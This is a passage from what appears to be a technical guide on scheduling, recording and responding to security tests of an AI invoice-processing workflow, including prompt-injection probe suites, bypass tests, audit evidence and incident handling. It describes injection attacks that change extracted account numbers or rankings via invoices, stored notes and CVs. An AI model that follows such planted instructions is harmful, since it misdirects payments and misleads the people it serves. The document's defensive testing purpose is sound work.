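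| Microsoft | Quarterly for high risk, half-yearly for lower risk | Extra scans after a model upgrade or new tool | Advisory |
| AWS | Automated scans on a schedule, exercises by risk | Scan on each deployment | Advisory |
| *Portal Walkthrough* | Monthly or quarterly, by type of attack | Retest after repairs | Advisory |

The invoice company doesn't have to follow any of these texts unless it seeks a certificate or a customer's contract requires one. Their intervals range from three days to a year, partly because they cover different kinds of work. A program can check a setting every three days, but a company would not hire a team of assessors that often.

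### How long a weakness stays open

The company can choose a test interval based on the number of invoices at risk. If a weakness appears at a random time and the company tests every T days, the next test is on average T/2 days away. With quarterly tests that is about 46 days, during which the workflow processes some 15,000 invoices, compared with 3.5 days and about 1,150 invoices with weekly tests.

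This assumes that the next test finds the weakness. If each run finds it with probability d, it takes 1/d runs on average. The first run comes after T/2 days and each further one adds T days, so the mean delay is:

T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2)

A weekly test that detects a weakness half the time therefore takes 10.5 days on average, three times as long as a perfect one.

| Interval | Mean delay, d = 1 | Invoices | Mean delay, d = 0.5 | Invoices |
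|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly | 0.5 days | 165 | 1.5 days | 490 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 1,150 | 10.5 days | 3,450 |
| Monthly | 15 days | 5,000 | 46 days | 15,000 |
| Quarterly | 46 days | 15,000 | 137 days | 45,000 |
| Yearly | 6 months | 60,000 | 18 months | 180,000 |

The average also hides some long delays. With the weekly test in the example, one weakness in sixteen survives four tests in a row.

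*Portal Walkthrough* gives a sample programme that runs 25 injection scenarios a month. If a weakness lets 2 percent of such attempts succeed, 25 independent attempts have a 40 percent chance of at least one success. Monthly testing would then take about two months on average, or 20,000 invoices, to expose the weakness.

Smaller, more frequent runs can find such a weakness sooner with the same number of probes. Suppose one probe in 100 succeeds. A monthly run of 300 probes finds the weakness after 16.5 days on average, while ten probes every night find it after 10 days. Each nightly run is too small to estimate a success rate, but the company can pool a month of runs to do so if the workflow hasn't changed during that time.

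In the formula, each run has an independent chance of detecting a weakness. But a suite with no photographed invoices will miss a flaw in reading photographs however often it runs. Testing with different methods reduces this problem. For 20x certification, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods per security indicator in Class C and four in Class D. If two methods each detect half of all weaknesses and their misses are unrelated, together they detect 75 percent, and the weekly test's mean delay falls from 10.5 to 5.8 days.

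Random arrival is also a poor assumption if an employee is stealing, because someone who knows that the bypass test runs on Mondays can remove a limit on Tuesday and restore it on Sunday. The company can instead test on a random day each week, which raises the mean delay only from 3.5 to about 4.1 days.

The exposure window lasts from when a weakness appears until it is repaired, so it also includes the time staff take to read the test result and act on it. If that takes eight days, replacing weekly tests with nightly ones shortens the average window only from 11.5 to 8.5 days. The company would gain more by stopping automatic payments as soon as a serious test fails.

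### Proof tests in functional safety

Engineers face a similar problem with safety equipment in factories. An emergency valve may sit unused for years, and it can stick without anyone noticing until it is needed. Engineers therefore operate it at regular intervals, which they call proof testing. If hidden failures occur at a rate of λ per year and each proof test finds all of them, the chance that the valve is broken when needed is about λT/2, where T is the number of years between tests. A valve that sticks once in 50 years on average and is tested yearly has about a 1 percent chance of failing when needed. The international standard IEC 61508 sets target ranges for this probability, and engineers can choose the test interval to meet them.

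The same arithmetic applies to the bank-account check. Suppose it fails unnoticed once every two years. It is then down 6 percent of the time with quarterly tests, 0.5 percent with weekly tests, and 0.07 percent with nightly tests. Suppose also that 50 hostile invoices arrive each month and the model passes on the attacker's account in 2 percent of them, so the check has to stop one wrong payment a month. About three wrong payments would get through every four years with quarterly tests, compared with one every 17 years with weekly tests.

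The comparison with valves has limits. Engineers know how often valves stick from records of many similar valves, but the invoice company has no such records for a new control and has to start with a guess. Unlike stuck valves, gaps in the invoice workflow also attract attackers. An attacker who finds one will send more invoices through it, so losses grow faster than the formula predicts. Weaknesses that outsiders can discover therefore need shorter test intervals.

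In functional safety, some faults escape the regular proof test and last until a full overhaul, so engineers use the overhaul interval to calculate how long these faults go undetected. Similarly, a weakness in the invoice workflow that the fixed suite doesn't cover goes undetected until the adaptive test, however often the suite runs. A test can also cause a fault, for example when a technician forgets to reopen a valve. Someone could likewise leave the switch that simulates payments in the wrong position, so the company should check it after every run.

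### Cost, staff time and false alarms

More frequent tests shorten the delay but cost more. Let c be the cost of one run, w the number of weaknesses that appear in a year, and L the loss per day while one is open. Testing every T days costs 365c/T a year, and the expected loss is wLT/2. The total is lowest at:

T = √(730c / (wL))

Suppose two weaknesses appear each year and each costs 100 euros a day, equivalent to one wrong payment of about 3,000 euros a month. The costs per run below are also assumptions.

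| Test | Cost of one run | Best interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic request to pay an unlisted account | 0.30 euros | 1 day |
| Split order and duplicate invoice, with staff clearing up afterwards | 15 euros | 7 days |
| Full injection suite, with half a day to read the results | 200 euros | 27 days |
| Adaptive test that takes a specialist a week | 2,500 euros | 96 days |
| Assessment by an outside company | 40,000 euros | 382 days |

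The best interval grows with the square root of the test's cost, so a test that costs 100 times as much should run a tenth as often. The square root also reduces the effect of bad estimates. If the true loss is four times the estimate, the best interval is half the calculated one. A test that misses more weaknesses should run more often. If the injection suite finds a weakness only half the time, its best interval falls from 27 to about 16 days. The calculation leaves out harm that is hard to price, such as a supplier's lost trust, so the company should treat these intervals as upper limits.

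More frequent testing produces more false alarms. Suppose the company runs twelve statistical checks every night and each has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm. It would get about 44 false alarms a year, compared with two real weaknesses, and staff would soon stop reading the alarms. The program can repeat a failed check at once and raise an alarm only if it fails again. If chance results are independent, this cuts false alarms to about one every two years. However, a weakness that each check detects half the time must now be detected twice in a row, which raises the mean delay from 1.5 to 3.5 days.

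A bypass test should trigger an alert the first time it fails. If the payment system accepts a request to pay an unlisted account, someone should be told that night, even if the system refuses the next such request.

If the nightly program reports only failures, a night without a report can mean either that every test passed or that none ran. FedRAMP requires providers to treat failures of their detection process as vulnerabilities. The invoice company can follow this rule by having a separate program raise an alarm when the expected number of results hasn't arrived by morning.

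### A schedule for the invoice workflow

The schedule below combines these intervals with the tests from earlier sections. Staff hours are averages per month and leave out repairs.

| When | Injection probing | Bypass testing | Output integrity | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every invoice | None | Compare payments with the bank-account check's decisions, with a daily total | Format, sum and hash checks | Alarms only |
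| Every night | 10 varied probes, with simulated payments | Request to an unlisted account, comparison of live settings with approved ones | 200 reference invoices, fixed queries to the model | 2 |
| Every week, on a random day | None | Split order, duplicate invoice, attempt to edit the supplier file, marked invoice in the approval queue | None | 2 |
| Every month | Full suite of 345 attempts, plus 60 clean invoices | None | 60 real invoices checked by hand, 50 new reference invoices | 15 |
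| Every quarter | Adaptive test of up to 500 attempts | Every forbidden payment by every route, controls made unavailable in the copy | Harmless test values in every program that reads the output | 16 |
| Every year | Outside assessor | Outside assessor | Outside assessor | 2 |
| Every change | The tests in the trigger table | The tests in the trigger table | The tests in the trigger table | Varies |

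The regular tests take about 37 hours a month, a little under a quarter of a full-time job. They also need about 6,900 model runs a month, compared with 10,000 real invoices. The reference set accounts for 6,000 of those runs, so running it every other night would save 3,000 runs a month and add at least half a day to the mean delay.

A full run after a change can replace the next scheduled run. If the company changes its prompt on the 20th and runs the whole injection suite, the next monthly run is due a month later. A team that does this every week might never need scheduled runs, while a stable workflow would rely on them entirely. The adaptive test stays on its own schedule regardless.

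After a year, the company should revisit the schedule and replace the guessed figures with its own. If six weaknesses appeared instead of two, the best intervals shrink by about 40 percent, and the monthly suite should run roughly every two weeks. A year without findings is weaker evidence for longer intervals, since the tests may be missing weaknesses. Before lengthening an interval, the company can switch off a control in the copy, or plant a known error there, and count how many runs pass before a test finds it.

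## Recording results as evidence

An external auditor who examines the company's accounts in January did not see the tests run during the year and has to rely on the company's records. Those records should let the auditor write a sentence such as "The security team tested the input filter, rule set 12, every month from July to December, and it met its limits in five of six runs," which gives the control, version, period, tester and result. A statement such as "AI security testing passed in the third quarter" omits most of these details and may describe a model that the company has since replaced.

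The PCAOB ranks ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and performing the control again. An auditor can inspect a summary page with a green tick, but needs a full record to score the test again and compare the results.

### A completed record

An evidence record stores enough detail about one test run for someone else to check or repeat it. This example covers the injection run of 300 attempts and 60 clean invoices. The identifiers and dates are invented.

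| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | R-2026-10-014 |
| Control | C1, input filter, rule set 12 |
| Test | T2, injection suite version 1, 20 probe types in five channels |
| Claim | Instructions in outside text change neither the extracted account nor the match decision |
| Model | Pinned version, the version named in each response, and that day's fixed-query result (no change) |
| Configuration | Hashes of prompt 31, the model settings and the tool list |
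| Environment | Test copy with simulated payments, configuration identical to the live workflow's at 20:00 |
| Time | 5 October 2026, 20:10 to 23:25 UTC |
| Tester | Test program 4.2, run by the security team, which does not maintain the prompt |
| Inputs | 300 invoices with planted text and 60 clean ones, each with its hash |
| Repetitions | Three per probe type and channel |
| Judge | Comparison program 2.3, no model involved |
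| Raw outputs | Model inputs, responses and tool calls for all 360 invoices |
| Expected result | At most 5% of attempts succeed, no probe type succeeds in every run through a channel, and at least 90% of clean invoices come out right |
| Actual result | 9 of 300 succeeded (3%, interval 1.2 to 7.6%), two probe types succeeded in every run through the stored notes, 59 of 60 clean invoices came out right |
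| Verdict | Fail |
| Exceptions | 31, listed singly: 9 successful attacks, 21 attacked invoices stopped or mishandled, 1 clean invoice mishandled |
| Not covered | Photographed invoices, the bank-account check |
| Sign-off | Security analyst on 6 October, workflow owner on 7 October |

Storing the raw outputs lets the company score them again if someone later finds a bug in the comparison program. Teams are tempted to delete them first because they take up the most space. Without them, the company would have to rerun the suite, possibly on a model that the provider has since changed. A second run will also rarely produce exactly the same number of successes as the first, whereas scoring the same outputs twice should give the same count.

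The test program saves the expected result before the first attempt, so the timestamps show that nobody fitted the limits to the outcome. It also compares the copy's configuration with the live one, in case they now differ. The record states what the run did not cover so that the company doesn't file it as evidence that the bank-account check works. That check would have stopped some of these attacks, but the run ended before reaching it.

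For AI processes in areas of significant impact, COSO similarly asks for a "bill of materials" detailed enough for an investigation or audit, such as logs of prompts, outputs, system messages, model version, parameters and plugins. It also warns against documenting so much that the process becomes inefficient. The test program should therefore fill in almost every field of the test record automatically, which also avoids copying errors. The analyst explains the exceptions, and the owner signs to confirm having seen the failure, but the result remains a failure.

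### From single runs to a period

The record above is evidence about one evening. To support a claim about a longer period, the auditor needs a list of every run that should have happened and a result for each. The list comes from the test schedule and the log of changes. If the company changed its prompt twice between July and September, for example, the list should include a run for each change as well as the scheduled runs.

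| Prompt version | In force | Nights | Nightly probe runs with a result | Full injection suite after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 July to 18 August | 49 | 49 | Done before July |
| 30 | 19 to 27 August | 9 | 9 | No record |
| 31 | 28 August to 30 September | 34 | 31 | 28 August |

Three nights without a result and one missing suite run count as four exceptions for the quarter, whatever the recorded results show. About 3,000 invoices went through prompt 30, and the only evidence that it resisted injection comes from 90 probes in the nightly runs.

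Missed runs have to count as exceptions because they may not happen at random. The migration that left the approval step off for eleven days could easily have stopped the nightly test program too, leaving no log entries for those nights. A company could then truthfully report that every completed run passed, even though the approval step had been off.

Repeated runs also stay in the log. If a test fails at two in the morning and passes when an engineer reruns it at nine, the auditor should see both results and the engineer's explanation. Otherwise, a team that discards failures as technical glitches will approach a perfect pass rate however poorly its controls work.

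### How many cases auditors sample

Auditors also draw their own samples from a control's real operations, such as approvals of large payments. The PCAOB lists how often a control operates among the factors that affect its risk, but does not set sample sizes. Audit firms have customary sample sizes for controls that people perform, which vary between firms, and auditors use larger samples when the risk is greater.

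| How often the control operates | Customary sample for a year | Example in the invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1 | Review of the outside assessor's report |
| Quarterly | 2 | Review of the adaptive test |
| Monthly | 2 to 5 | Hand check of 60 real invoices |
| Weekly | 5 to 15 | Review of the split-order test |
| Daily | 20 to 40 | Reading the nightly results |
| Many times a day | 25 to 60 | Approval of payments above 5,000 euros |

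These samples are small compared with those in the injection tests. Under the US Government Accountability Office's audit manual, a sample of 45 with no deviations supports the conclusion, with 90 percent confidence, that a control deviates at most 5 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to a clean test run. If the true failure rate were 5 percent, the chance of 45 clean cases would be 0.95^45, or just under 10 percent. With 25 clean cases, the upper limit rises to 8.8 percent.

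A random sample of payments can easily miss a short outage of the approval step. If the step is off for eleven days of the year and large payments arrive evenly, 3 percent of them go out without approval. A random sample of 25 would contain none of those payments 47 percent of the time, and a sample of 45 would miss them 25 percent of the time. The nightly settings check and the comparison of payments with logged decisions would both reveal the outage, so their results are stronger evidence, provided the auditor has checked that the list of payments is complete.

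Auditors often test a control in ordinary software once for each type of case and then rely on the company's control over program changes. Neither step suits a filter that uses a model, so the auditor needs a measured rate and its interval.

### Independent testers and working tools

The PCAOB lets external auditors make more use of other people's test results when those people are competent and objective. The engineers who write the invoice prompt are competent but hardly objective about whether it resists attack. They can still run the nightly tests, as long as they cannot edit the limits, the log or the reserved probes. The security team should run the monthly suite, and internal auditors can rescore a few of its records. Whoever tests the approval step should not report to anyone who approves payments. Outside testers, whom certificates such as AIUC-1 require, are most useful where everyone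 inside the company gets their information from the same team.

An independent tester can still have a broken tool. COSO says that monitoring systems need to be monitored too. For the bank-account check, the test program requests a payment to an unlisted account every night and records a pass when the payment system refuses. If the program's login has expired, the system refuses every request, so the program records a pass whether or not the account check works.

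Sending a permitted request alongside the forbidden one reveals an expired login, because both requests fail. It wouldn't reveal that the test program records "refused" whatever answer comes back. To catch that fault, the company can run the program once a week against a copy of the workflow in which someone has deliberately switched off the check that blocks the forbidden request. The program should report a failure. If it reports a pass, the company can't rely on any result since the last successful trial, so it loses at most a week of evidence. The log should show the outcome of each trial next to the results it supports.

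### Protecting the records from changes

People under pressure may want to make an old result look better. As with the payment data, a plain hash does not stop someone who can replace both the record and its hash. A hash chain makes this harder because each new record includes the hash of the one before it. If someone changes the record of 5 October, it no longer matches the hash stored in the next record, and correcting that hash breaks the match with the record after it. An employee with enough access could still rebuild the whole chain, but if the company sends the latest hash to its auditor every week, the rebuilt chain won't match the hashes the auditor holds.

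Append-only storage adds further protection by letting users add records but not change or delete them before a set date. The company should test this control like any other. An administrator tries to alter and delete a marked record, and the tester checks that both attempts fail and appear in the log.

Neither method shows that a record was true when the program wrote it, or that the company stored every run. Someone could run a test five times and keep only the run that passed. To prevent this, the program adds an opening entry to the chain before each run and a closing entry after it, and an opening entry without a closing one counts as an exception.

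### Retention and sensitive material

An audit of the 2026 accounts that ends in March 2027 needs records from January 2026, so the company has to keep them for at least 15 months. Contracts, tax rules and open disputes may extend that period. Data protection law may require the company to delete raw outputs from real invoices sooner, which is another reason to test with invented invoices.

Another reason to protect the attack texts is that anyone who reads a working injection can use it. The record should describe each probe by technique, channel and result, and point to the text in a separate encrypted store with its own access log. The company should also deny AI assistants access to that store. If an employee asks an assistant to summarise a year of test records that contain the planted instructions in full, the assistant may follow them.

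Auditors must still be able to check text that the company withholds. The record can include a hash of that text, which an auditor with supervised access to the original can recalculate and compare. A hash alone is weak protection for short values such as account numbers, because an outsider could hash millions of possible numbers until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the text before hashing it and storing that value with the withheld text.

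### OSCAL, a common format for results

A spreadsheet may be enough for one workflow, but a company that reports to several customers or regulators benefits from a common format, such as the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), which NIST maintains. NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes its model for assessment results, which programs can read as XML, JSON or YAML. Every results file must refer to an assessment plan, which identifies the system and its security documentation. The invoice company would put its claims, test conditions and expected results in the plan, separate from the outcome.

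| Part of an OSCAL results file | Contents for the injection run |
|---|---|
| Reviewed controls | The input filter |
| Assessment subject | The test copy, its model and its configuration |
| Assessment assets | The security team, the test program and the rules for the test |
| Assessment log | Start and end times of each action |
| Observation | The 9 successes, with the raw outputs as evidence |
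| Risk | An outsider can change extracted fields through the stored notes |
| Finding | The control did not meet its objective |
| Attestation | The assessor's statements about the run |

Because the format separates observations, risks and findings, a record of nine successful attacks shouldn't need revising when opinions about their seriousness change. The format can also record false positives, adjusted risks and an expiry date for the results. NIST's *Assessment Results Model v1.2.2 XML Format Index* includes an entry for the person or tool behind each observation, risk and finding. NIST doesn't prescribe which tools produce observations.

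NIST based the model on FedRAMP's security assessment report and extended it to continuous assessment, so it best fits companies that sell cloud services to US agencies. None of its main parts is specific to AI, so the invoice company would have to add the number of repetitions and the judge version, or attach its own record as evidence.

An OSCAL file must get a new identifier and modification time whenever its content changes, which lets other programs detect the revision. This does little against tampering, because someone who alters a result can leave both values unchanged.

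### Why a risk identifier needs its edition

Many companies label their findings with numbers from OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main security risks, and these numbers change between editions. In OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, LLM06 means that a model has more functions, permissions or freedom to act than its task needs. OWASP (2026) lists a new edition dated 3 August 2026, and a sponsor quoted in the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement puts Excessive Agency at number three.

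Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, lists the new identifiers in full. LLM06:2026 is Unbounded Consumption, uncontrolled use that runs up costs or degrades the service. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the risks in the same order. Only the first two risks kept their numbers, so the other eight numbers now refer to different risks.

| Test in the invoice workflow | Risk | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
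|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | Prompt Injection | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Model's login tries to edit the supplier file | Excessive Agency | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Reference invoices with known totals | Misinformation | LLM09 | LLM07 |
| Formatting code in a supplier name | Improper Output Handling | LLM05 | LLM10 |

If the permission test failed in June and the record says only "LLM06", an auditor who reads it in December with the new list would look for excessive costs. The record should say "LLM06:2025". When the company changes editions, it should keep that label and add the new one beside it. A chart of findings per category also has to use one edition throughout, or the number of LLM06 findings will appear to jump or drop in August.

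### When management relies on AI output

Companies listed in the United States must assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the controls that keep material errors out of the accounts. Under COSO's working definition for this purpose, management relies on AI when it depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that such a control is well designed or works.

Management therefore relies on the model when an employee approves an 8,000-euro invoice based on the model's summary, but not when the employee repeats the match and documents it. Below 5,000 euros, nobody repeats the match. If management cites those automatic matches as evidence that the company records its costs correctly, it relies on the model for nearly all invoices.

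Where there is reliance, COSO expects the evidence to meet the usual standard for financial reporting controls. It asks for three things in particular:

- The company documents the prompt, the configuration and the model version.
- It explains how it chose its samples and how it resolved exceptions.
- It keeps enough evidence to support both the design and the operation of the control.

For the monthly hand check, the company would record why it reads 60 invoices, 20 of each document type, and what happened to each invoice that came out wrong. "We checked a sample and found no significant problems" would not meet the standard. COSO accepts proportionately less evidence when there is no reliance.

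If a judge model checks the summaries on the approval screen, and management cites the low number of errors it finds as proof that approvers get accurate information, management also depends on the judge's output. The judge's prompt, version and calibration therefore need the same records. Human checks of the summaries reduce that dependence.

COSO presents its definition as a way to stay consistent with emerging practice, and it isn't an auditing rule. An external auditor may use a different definition, so the company should agree on one with the auditor before the year starts. Any evidence the workflow doesn't store during the year can't be recovered later.

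### The EU AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act has its own record-keeping rules for systems it classes as high-risk. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the main requirements. They apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. These dates do not depend on when technical standards are ready.

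| Article | Duty | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | Provider |
| 15 | The system is appropriately accurate, robust and secure, and stays so | Provider |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider |
| 26(6) | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer, the organisation using the system |
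| 72 | Monitor the system after its release, following a written plan | Provider |

Paying invoices is not among the Annex III uses, so these duties probably do not bind the invoice company. They would bind a company whose workflow reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and an applicant can plant instructions in a CV as easily as a supplier can in an invoice. Article 15 covers resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to alter its outputs. That includes instructions in a CV that change the applicant's ranking, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection, so recurring injection tests would be natural evidence of compliance.

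The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs to capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after release, and supervision by the deployer. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the match, so other providers have to work out which events are relevant. These logs cover real use, so they complement the test records but can't replace them.

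Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers. Six months is too short for a yearly audit and may be too short for enforcement. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office, the EU's central supervisor, can order companies to retain data and has five years to act on an infringement, but only for the systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems in very large online platforms and search engines.

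The monitoring plan under Article 72 is part of the system's technical documentation, which providers need from the same dates. Under the amended wording on EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, the Commission must publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027. That leaves three months before the Annex III date, so a provider that waits for the template will have little time to collect a baseline. A schedule of recurring tests, with limits and owners, would supply much of the plan.

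Change records also matter legally. The Legal 500 explains that the Act covers a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that claims this exemption in 2029 will need to show what it changed and when.

### Proof drills

A company can have complete test records and still be unable to explain an individual payment. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (The Regulatory Review, March 2026), Kostakis Bouzoukas, who works on the governance of large software systems, proposes a recurring exercise to address this problem. A team picks one recent case in which AI affected the outcome and rebuilds it from stored records within a fixed time. An independent reviewer then follows the file from beginning to end. Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some workflows, adjusted to the risk.

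Suppose the auditor picks a 4,200-euro invoice that the workflow paid on 9 September.

| What the file has to contain | For this invoice |
|---|---|
| What happened | The email as it arrived, the extracted fields, the match decision, the payment and any correction by staff, all with times |
| The system in force | The model version, prompt 31, the 5,000-euro limit, the filter's rules and the approval of the latest change |
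| What the outcome relied on | The purchase order and supplier record as they stood that day |
| Accountability and learning | The responsible owner, the checks on the payment, that period's test results and the reasons for later changes |

This company would most likely fail on the third row. Order systems often overwrite old values, so if a buyer corrected the purchase order on 15 September, the team can no longer show what the model compared the invoice with. Storing copies of the model's inputs would solve this. The test records wouldn't reveal the gap, because the testers control their own purchase orders and know what was in them.

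Bouzoukas limits the drill to cases where the model's output changed a consequential step compared with the process without AI. An automatic payment qualifies, but an invoice that an employee typed in and checked by hand does not. Teams may redact sensitive data in the file or replace it with structured summaries, as long as a reviewer can still trace and verify the evidence. Bouzoukas treats a failure to produce the file as a control gap that needs an owner and a new drill, not as wrongdoing in itself.

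The proposal illustrates the problem with a hypothetical firm that uses AI to prioritise complaints, and reports no results from real drills. Each drill also tests only one case, which is a very small sample. If the company can't reconstruct one payment in ten, a quarterly drill has a 34 percent chance of finding such a payment within a year, and a monthly drill has a 72 percent chance. The auditor or another outsider should choose the case at random, and should sometimes choose an invoice that the workflow held or rejected, because teams tend to keep better records of the payments they made.

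## What to do when a test fails

On 13 October 2026, a tester resubmits an invoice that the company has already paid, with a hyphen added to its number, and the workflow pays it again. The same weekly test passed on 6 October. The company has to confirm that the test was sound, preserve the evidence, restrict what the workflow may do, find the cause, fix it, retest, and decide whether the failure is a deficiency, meaning that the control is badly designed or not working.

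When a failure could cost a lot of money, the company can restrict the workflow before checking whether the test itself was wrong. It should do this if, for example, the payment system accepts a request to pay an unlisted account. A needless restriction interrupts work for a few hours, but delaying a necessary one could do much more harm.

### A faulty test or a real weakness

Accounts staff reverse the test payments. If they reversed the first payment before the second invoice arrived, the company no longer counted that invoice as paid, and the workflow was right to pay it. The ledger will show whether they did. Other faults in a test, such as an expired login or a copy whose settings no longer match the live workflow, also leave traces.

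Drug makers face the same question when a sample fails a laboratory test. *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lets a firm throw out a result only if it has found and documented an error that could have caused it. The firm should set the maximum number of retests in advance and report every result. FDA inspectors had found firms that repeated a test until it passed and then ignored the failures, which the agency calls "testing into compliance".

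Rerunning a test until it passes is even less informative for a language model. An injection that works 90 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 reruns, so a team that stops at the first pass can pass a workflow with almost any weakness. Reruns can also destroy the conditions that produced the failure, for example by adding to the workflow's stored notes or marking a purchase order as paid, and the provider may change the model in the meantime.

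A single failure in a test that depends on a model counts as an intermittent weakness unless someone finds a fault in the test, even if every retest passes. This differs from drug testing. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug must contain 90 to 110 percent of its labelled strength. The first test gives 89.5 percent, and seven retests give between 98.8 and 99.1 percent. If a thorough investigation finds no other problem, the firm might reasonably release the batch, because the strength is a fixed amount and seven results agree on it. But if an injection succeeds once and then fails seven times, the company has measured a success rate of 12.5 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 2 to 47 percent, and an attacker needs only one success.

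For such tests, the plan might prescribe 20 logged reruns in the copy. The duplicate check is ordinary software, so it should fail the same way each time. If it fails only sometimes, the likely cause is timing, such as two invoices arriving at the same moment.

If the test was faulty, the company has no result for that week and should run a corrected test the same day. The FDA expects laboratory errors to be rare and treats frequent ones as a sign of poor training, equipment or care. A company that keeps invalidating its failed tests should likewise investigate its test program.

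### Preserving the evidence

Containment can erase evidence. A rollback replaces the prompt and settings that were in use, and clearing the stored notes removes any instruction an attacker planted there. The company should therefore first copy the prompt, settings, notes and logs and suspend automatic deletion, which a program can do in minutes.

Security staff used to ordinary incidents may look in the wrong places. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that traditional incident response assumes that systems behave the same way each time, that flaws can be patched, and that the evidence is in system logs and disk images. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends capturing prompt logs, model activity, tool executions and changes to memory.

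The first written account should separate what happened from what people think it means, as *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* advises. For example, "The workflow paid the test invoice twice" is an observation, whereas "The output check is broken" is an explanation. An early explanation tends to stop people from looking for others.

### Reducing what the workflow may do

The company can limit the damage from a weakness in five main ways. In the table, we assume that 40 percent of invoices are between 500 and 5,000 euros and that an employee needs ten minutes for each one.

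| Choice | Speed | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back to the last version that passed | Minutes if the company kept that version, otherwise a day or more | Recent improvements, and old faults return | Weaknesses the old version shares, and changes on the provider's side |
| Remove a tool or input channel | Minutes | Staff do that part by hand | The other tools and channels |
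| Lower the payment limit to 500 euros | Minutes, if two people are there to approve the change | 130 more approvals a day, or 22 hours of work | Smaller payments, and errors an approver can't see |
| Send every invoice to people | Hours or days, because staff have to be free | 55 hours of work a day | Human mistakes, and the model's errors if staff copy its fields |
| Stop all payments | Minutes, with a working kill switch | 330 more invoices wait each day | Payments that have already left for the bank |

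The right response depends on the failure. For duplicates, the company can hold every invoice with the same supplier and amount as another from the past year. If that catches 20 invoices a day, handling them takes about three hours of work. Lowering the limit would do little, because a duplicate looks like an ordinary invoice to an approver. Rolling back the output check would help if a recent change caused the fault, but nobody knows that on the first day. If the failure were an injection through the stored notes, the company would switch off the notes.

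Local containment is safe only if the team knows what it has to contain. *Incident Response Playbook for Agent Systems* accepts it when the team understands how far the damage could spread, can isolate the risky path and knows exactly which version is running. A team that cannot separate the affected part from the rest usually has to roll back everything.

COSO recommends a playbook that matches common AI failures to corrective actions agreed in advance. For example, if the nightly test request to pay an unlisted account succeeds, the test program could stop automatic payments itself and leave the decision to resume to a person. CSC, the Isle of Man's cyber security centre, advises bringing AI features back gradually, with stronger approvals, filtering and monitoring. After a restart, the invoice company might have employees check the first 100 invoices against the originals.

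### Finding and repairing the cause

COSO wants companies to widen their usual list of root causes for generative AI to include configuration errors, retrieval problems, prompt design, poor data, model changes that bypassed change control, and vendor changes. To find the cause, the tester restores one component at a time in the copy and repeats the failed test. If the test passes with last week's output check and fails with this week's, while everything else stays the same, the output check is at fault.

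Suppose the change log then shows that on Friday 9 October an engineer edited the rule that compares invoice numbers, so that it would accept a new supplier's format. The edit also made the rule treat a number with a hyphen as new. Nobody tested the edit, because the company's list of changes that trigger a test did not include changes to the output check. The company has to correct the rule and also add those changes to the list, since their omission let the fault reach the live workflow.

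*Portal Walkthrough* sets deadlines by severity for teams to repair weaknesses. They repair critical ones at once, high-severity ones within seven days and medium-severity ones within 30. This workflow handles about 10,000 invoices in 30 days, so the containment measure should stay in place until the repair passes its retest.

The retest repeats the failed test, adds variations such as a space or a leading zero, and includes honest invoices with similar numbers. If an injection worked one time in five, the company needs at least 14 clean runs to be fairly confident that the repair helped. Staff then add the case that exposed the failure to the regression suite. In COSO's example of an expense-monitoring model, staff test the retrained model side by side with the old one, and the control owner and reviewers sign off before it goes live. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines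 for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to verify that companies retest repaired models, under adversarial conditions where applicable, and that accountable people approved the repair plan.

### The look-back

The test can't show whether the workflow paid real invoices twice. To find out, the company needs a look-back, a review of the real work the workflow processed while the control may have been failing. The workflow handled about 2,300 invoices between the pass on 6 October and the failure on 13 October. If the copy confirms that the edit on 9 October caused the fault, the look-back shrinks to four days and about 1,300 invoices. Until then, the company should plan to review all 2,300.

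If the weakness is intermittent, the look-back should start earlier than the last passed test. Suppose a weekly test uses one injection that works half the time. Even with the weakness present, the workflow would have a 50 percent chance of passing any one test, but only a 3 percent chance of passing five in a row. The look-back should therefore go back five weeks and cover about 11,500 invoices.

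If software can detect the harm, the company can use it to narrow the search. Otherwise, the company starts with the invoices most likely to be affected.

| Failed test | Invoices to recheck | How to recheck them |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate invoice | Those with the same supplier and amount as another in the past year | Staff compare the documents |
| Request to pay an unlisted account | All payments | Software compares each account with the supplier file as it stood that day |
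| Hidden text that changed a field | Those with hidden text in the stored original | Staff compare the page with the extracted fields |
| Misread amounts on scans | All 184 or so scans in the week | Staff enter the amounts again without seeing the model's answers |

The review has to use the outputs the workflow stored at the time, because running the old invoices through the model again shows what it would do today, which may be different. The review should also cover invoices that the workflow wrongly held, since their suppliers are still waiting for payment.

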